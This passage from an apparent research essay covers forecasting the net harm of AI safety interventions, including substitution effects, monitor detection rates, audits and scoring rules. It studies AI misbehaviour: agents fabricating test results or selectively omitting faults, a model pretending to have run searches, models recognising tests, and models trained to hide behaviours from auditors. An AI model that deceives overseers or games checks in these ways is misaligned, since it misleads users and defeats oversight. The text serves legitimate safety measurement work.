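Risk compensation can do more damage when it spreads to people whom the measure does not protect. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* modelled a programme that would prevent 11,200 infections over 20 years. If condom use fell by ten percentage points among newly circumcised men, the programme would lose only about a tenth of its benefit. But many other men there have traditional foreskin cuts, which protect much less. If condom use fell by 10% among them as well, there would be 4,120 more infections than without the programme. Similarly, users who hear that a model no longer fabricates test results might stop checking its legal or medical advice, which the penalty did not improve. A forecaster should therefore estimate u for all uses of the product, including those the intervention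 did not target.

### Rare catastrophes

A very rare event can affect expected harm more than everything a developer observes. At p = 0.2, the penalty in the worked example prevents 36,000 units of harm a year. Suppose it also makes the agent slightly more likely to hide a fault that causes a catastrophe of 100 million units, and this raises the yearly probability of that catastrophe from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000. Expected harm from the catastrophe then rises by 40,000 units a year, which is more than the penalty prevents. Yet the catastrophe would not happen in more than 99.9% of years, and in those years the penalty would appear to work.

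If the intervention changes the yearly probability of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would do L units of harm, the forecaster adds dL to the net harm. Nobody can estimate d from a few years of use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse probability bands, such as powers of ten, for events with little or no history. In this example, an added probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 means between 1,000 and 100,000 units of extra harm. The penalty prevents 36,000 units, so the forecaster can't tell whether the intervention reduces or increases total harm, and should say so. Anterola and colleagues similarly found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

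It is therefore better to report ordinary and catastrophic harm separately before combining them. To separate them, a forecaster could use the definition in the California and New York laws that Anterola and colleagues cite. These laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

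Overestimating uncertain risks is not always cautious when calculating a net effect. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests using the upper end of the plausible range for a harm such as self-harm by users, which is reasonable when judging that harm alone. In a net calculation, however, a high estimate of the targeted harm makes the intervention look better, and a high estimate of the substitute harm makes it look worse. The result should include both extremes.

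### Choosing a starting value for p

No one has measured p for a deployed AI system, so a first estimate has to come from comparable cases. The ranges below are judgements based on those cases, and a forecaster should replace them as soon as there is direct evidence.

| Situation | Comparable cases | Starting p |
|---|---|---|
| Training blocks some exploits while others still earn full reward | Flawed graders for code, patched loopholes, pneumococcal carriage | 0.7 to 1 |
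| Determined users have an easy alternative | OxyContin patients, Parler users | 0.6 to 1 |
| Casual users would need some effort to switch | Local crime prevention, motorcycle theft | 0 to 0.3 |
| Training penalises one of several possible replies | No direct measurement | Substitute's share of the other replies |
| The behaviours do not compete, or the grader catches every alternative | HPV types, complete tests for code | 0 to 0.05 |
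| Training rewards many good traits together | OpenAI's experiment with 15 traits | 0, with cross-protection |

The highest values of p suit cases where replacement was nearly complete. Nurhonen and Auranen write that other serotypes had "almost invariably" replaced lost vaccine-type carriage. Their finding is about carriage, not disease, so the corresponding p in an AI forecast applies to the number of events, before any adjustment for severity. Crime prevention justifies a much lower p, because displacement was the exception in the evaluations Guerette and Bowers reviewed.

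When training penalises one kind of reply, the vaccine model's proportional assumption gives a reasonable default estimate, which the forecaster can raise or lower depending on how the grader scores the substitute. In the worked example, the substitute was absent before the penalty, so the default estimate would be zero. That would be too low if the model could easily learn to omit. A small training run with the penalty would give better evidence.

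A p near zero is reasonable when two faults do not compete or when the grader penalises both. If the targeted behaviour was already very rare, there will be few substitute events even if p is higher. Neither point rules out displacement by users.

Other misbehaviours should fall when they share a cause with the targeted one and the intervention acts on that cause. The experiments on emergent misalignment and on rewarding good traits provide the best evidence for this. If an experimenter calculates p by dividing the change in another behaviour by the number of targeted events removed, a fall in that behaviour makes p negative. The forecaster can enter the fall as a negative p or as cross-protection, but not as both, because that would count it twice.

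Forecasters need to convert test scores before using them for c₃, because c₃ is a proportional reduction. In OpenAI's experiment, the average gain was 3.6 percentage points on evaluations built from real user traffic. If that gain means a misbehaviour falls from 20% of replies to 16.4%, c₃ is 18%. If the misbehaviour started at 50%, c₃ is about 7%. Entering 3.6% would underestimate the cross-protection in both cases.

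### Can severity be put on one scale?

Critics can reasonably object that a false test report, a stolen password and a death have no common unit. People may also tolerate different risks depending on whether they count lives lost or damage to quality of life (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Anterola and colleagues choose a separate unit for each field, and Murray and colleagues measure the harm from cyberattacks in dollars.

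Calculating the break-even p requires only the ratio between the severity of the targeted behaviour and that of its substitute, not a universal scale of severity. The two behaviours often cause the same type of damage, which makes them easier to compare. Fabricated and selective test reports, for example, both let faulty software through, so a developer could compare them by the average cost of repairing the faults. This works less well when the two cause different types of damage, as when a penalty on asking questions leads an agent to act without permission.

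Ranking harms by severity is sometimes enough to tell whether total harm will fall. *AI Harmonics* (2025) compares harms this way. If everyone agrees that the substitute is less severe than the targeted behaviour, and each removed event produces at most one substitute, total harm falls regardless of the exact severities. If the substitute is more severe, a ranking is not enough, because the net effect depends on how much more severe it is.

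When an intervention reduces one kind of harm and increases another, the forecaster can keep separate totals and calculate the exchange rate between them at which the net effect switches between benefit and harm. If a filter prevents $90 million in fraud but leads to six additional deaths, anyone who values preventing a death at more than $15 million would count it as a net harm. People who disagree about that value can still use the same forecast. Separate totals also show who benefits and who is harmed, which a single total would hide.

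Graded scales are a workable compromise, but they can hide the ratio between two harms. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. A targeted event that kills 11 people and a substitute that kills 100 would fall in the same band, implying a break-even p of 1 instead of the actual 0.11. A forecaster who has only bands should repeat the calculation with the values at both ends of each band.

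## Estimating the unseen harm and scoring the forecast

The net-harm formula requires rates for behaviours that ordinary monitoring mostly misses. A developer can measure some of these rates by changing how it samples, tests and trains. Other behaviours are too rare to count, so a forecaster has to extrapolate their rates or ask experts.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers examine randomly chosen tasks from real use, along with the agent's logs, whether or not a monitor flagged them. In the coding example, the penalty reduces total harm as long as fewer than 3% of tasks contain an omission. If the true rate is 1.8%, an audit of 1,000 tasks would find about 18 omissions, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 2.8%. Because that interval is entirely below 3%, the audit would show a benefit, which the monitors' raw counts could not do. If the true rate is 3.6%, the interval would be about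 2.6% to 4.9%, which includes 3%, so the developer would need a larger audit to be sure that harm had risen.

These figures assume that reviewers miss nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately check 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. If the reviewers miss faults independently, the true number of faulty conversations is about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for anyone to see, as a subtle substitute may be.

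An audit also covers only the users whose data the company may read, which often excludes business customers. Simulations of pneumococcal surveillance suggest taking larger samples less often when the budget is very small.

### Fresh tests and a fixed panel

A test becomes less informative once developers train on similar material. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling one of Anthropic's tests. Measured misalignment fell on that test but not on separate automated audits. The training therefore made misalignment harder to detect with that test without reducing it much.

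Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training and renewing them as they leak or become familiar. Renewal makes results from different years hard to compare, so a developer should run both the old and new tests on at least one pair of models. Models may also recognise the tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests and 5.4% of the real ones.

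The developer can also choose a fixed panel of behaviours that the intervention does not target and measure them in the same way before and after the intervention. A panel can miss substitutes that are not on its list. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated judge that noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order, but the judge had no category for such faults and scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass/fail check ignored the judge's scores, so all 220 conversations passed. A panel therefore needs an "other" category and someone to read the entries in it.

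Before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of unrelated changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT typically varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next.

### Replaying real conversations

Comparing copies trained with and without the intervention removes most unrelated changes, but the result still depends on the prompts and on chance differences between training runs. Training several copies of each kind reduces the effect of chance. To choose the prompts, a developer could use a method that Williams and colleagues tested on OpenAI's models. They took a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then checked the forecast by applying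 the same graders to real use.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

The sizes of the changes were harder to predict. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and on average the forecasts were no better than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

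They compared successive models rather than matched copies. Replaying the same conversations through two matched copies would be a better test for substitution, because software errors that affect both equally would cancel out. It would not show whether users trust the new model more or switch to a different one.

Outside auditors can do something similar with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of volunteered conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict rates of misalignment. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average. But for six categories related to agents' work, including misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, so public chat data would be a poor basis for forecasting the omissions in the coding example.

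### Correcting counts for detection

Suppose a monitor flags a share *a* of all tasks. It catches a share *d* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones. The true share of faulty tasks is then

(a − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to AI judges. When there are no false alarms, it simplifies to *a* / *d*.

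In the coding example with a replaced share of 0.2, the monitors recorded 1,800 omissions. The table shows how the conclusion depends on *d*, with severity fixed at 3 for an omission and 1 for a fabrication:

| Share of omissions caught | Estimated omissions | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 | +18% |
| 10% | 18,000 | −36% |
| 20% | 9,000 | −63% |

The result changes sign when *d* is 6%. To measure *d*, the developer could plant known omissions in the monitored work and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 5 of 50, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to tell whether the penalty helps. If they caught 50 of 500, it would be about 8% to 13%, and the penalty would reduce harm at any value in that range. Planted omissions may be easier to find than real ones, however, which would make the corrected count too low.

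False alarms distort the estimate most when faults are rare. If the monitors wrongly flagged one sound task in 1,000, the estimate at a *d* of 10% would drop from 18,000 omissions to about 8,100.

A monitor's count cannot be corrected for missed cases if the monitor flags nothing. The automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied reported no failures in one batch of 100 conversations, where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch, it had caught two of nine recurring problems. It tended to miss faults that are visible only by comparing different parts of a conversation. Selective omission is one such fault, because a reader has to compare the report with the log to notice it.

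The developer should also measure *d* separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that applying the same correction to two models can make the worse one look better. If the penalty makes omissions subtler, applying the untreated copy's detection rate to the treated copy will underestimate how many omissions the treated copy makes.

Detection can vary greatly between behaviours even with the same method. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but one that made models defer to users in only 17 of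 64. These figures measure whether an investigator notices a tendency, not how many individual faults a monitor catches, so they cannot be used directly as *d*. However, they show why a forecaster should not assume the same detection rate for a substitute as for the targeted behaviour.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

An audit of a few thousand tasks will probably contain no example of a behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model's reply to each test prompt will show the behaviour. This probability is often slightly above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. The paper then projects how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of prompts increases.

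In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability of the behaviour on any prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is two-thirds. The next two logarithms are −1.33 and −0.89, or about 5% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

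When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a rare behaviour deserves attention, but a tenfold error could easily reverse the sign of a net-harm estimate.

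The forecasts used AI-written prompts, extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and depended on later prompts resembling the test prompts. That condition would fail if attackers adapted to a new safeguard. The method also requires the forecaster to name the behaviour in advance, so it can produce estimates for a suspected substitute but cannot discover an unknown one.

### Expert estimates

Experts can estimate quantities that no test of a model measures, such as how many criminals would use it. Murray and colleagues ask experts to study the evidence, discuss it and then give estimates, which the researchers combine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links such estimates in a network that represents how the quantities depend on one another. It also compares language models with humans as estimators, though the two could agree and both be wrong.

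Expert estimates can rest on small samples. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) relied on 11 experts, who estimated that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5% to 10%. Those models included OpenAI's o1, so the figure is out of date.

Researchers have rarely checked such estimates against outcomes. One exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts. That result is a reason to include both groups, but the trial tested only one step on the way to an epidemic,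 so the full risk models remain unvalidated.

### What incident databases count

Two public databases collect reports of AI harm, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. An event enters only if someone notices the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, so sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers is much more likely to appear than slow or hidden harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large AI companies from English-speaking countries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they also lack the activity logs an investigator would need to work out what an agent did.

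Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD database, they found one relevant case in 2024 and three in 2025. They estimated that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations on the subject rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates rest largely on OpenAI's figures, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots, and they count bad replies, a much broader category than reported injuries. Still, the example shows that recorded incidents can triple while a product becomes safer per use.

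Substitution could cause recorded incidents to fall while total harm rises. Incident databases are therefore more useful for finding new types of harm than for measuring net harm.

### Three sample questions

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that a monitoring question specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts and over what period. A question about net harm also needs a comparison group and severity weights. The examples below assume that a developer or government has agreed to collect the data.

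1. On real tasks from April to June 2027, will a coding agent trained with a penalty on fabricated test results cause at least 20% less harm per task than one trained without it? The developer trains three copies of each kind and replays the same 5,000 random tasks through all six. By 31 March, outside experts publish a severity for each of ten faults and a rule for scoring any others. Reviewers who do not know which copy did the work count the faults and correct for detection. On 30 September 2027, the question resolves yes if the estimated reduction is at least 20% and no if it is smaller. It is void if the 95% interval is wider than 40 percentage points.

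2. By what percentage will the penalty change harm per customer from July to December 2027? The developer randomly gives 400 business customers the agent with or without the penalty. Auditors examine random tasks from each customer and estimate the total cost of faults of every kind. Because the measure is harm per customer, it includes the effects of heavier use and less careful checking. The question resolves on 31 March 2028 to the percentage difference between the two groups' averages.

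3. If at least three countries require image generators to block sexual deepfakes from 1 July 2027, will harm to victims there fall relative to similar countries without the rule? Researchers choose the comparison countries before that date and survey adults about fake images of themselves, whatever tool produced them. An image sent privately counts as 1 and one posted publicly as 5. The question resolves on 31 December 2028. The answer is yes if, between the year before the rule and the year after it, the weighted rate falls by at least 10% relative to the comparison countries, and no otherwise. If fewer than three countries adopt the rule, the question is void.

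The survey in the last question would miss victims who never learn of the images, but it would count displacement to other tools. Its comparison also gives weaker evidence than random assignment would, because countries that adopt the rule may differ in other ways.

### Why the targeted behaviour is the wrong measure

Suppose one forecaster ignores substitution and gives a 95% chance that the penalty will work. Another expects omissions to increase and gives 40%. The penalty then cuts fabrication by 90%, but total harm rises by 18%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the penalty worked and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.0025 and the second 0.36 if "work" means only reducing fabrication, but they score 0.90 and 0.16 if it means reducing total harm.

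The second forecaster could do well on the narrow question by predicting only fabrication, but the forecast would then leave out omissions. A developer who relied on it could choose the wrong intervention. A penalty that removes 90% of fabrications with a replaced share of 0.4 would look better than one that removes 60% with no replacement, although the first raises harm by 18% and the second lowers it by 60%.

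The Brier score works poorly for very rare events. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a forecast of zero gets the same expected score as a forecast of two in 10,000. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still gives a finite score to a forecast of zero. They tested it only on small models whose true probabilities they could establish.

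Whatever the scoring rule, a net-harm forecast should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming no substitution or that all other replies grow in proportion. Otherwise, a good score may only mean that the question was easy.

### Existing forecasts conditional on safeguards

The closest published example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. The experts expected safeguards to bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

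The outcome is well chosen because it counts an epidemic whichever model the attackers used, so it includes epidemics caused by attackers who switched models. It does not count other harms that the safeguards might cause or prevent. The forecasts will also be almost impossible to score. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so one such year would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate.
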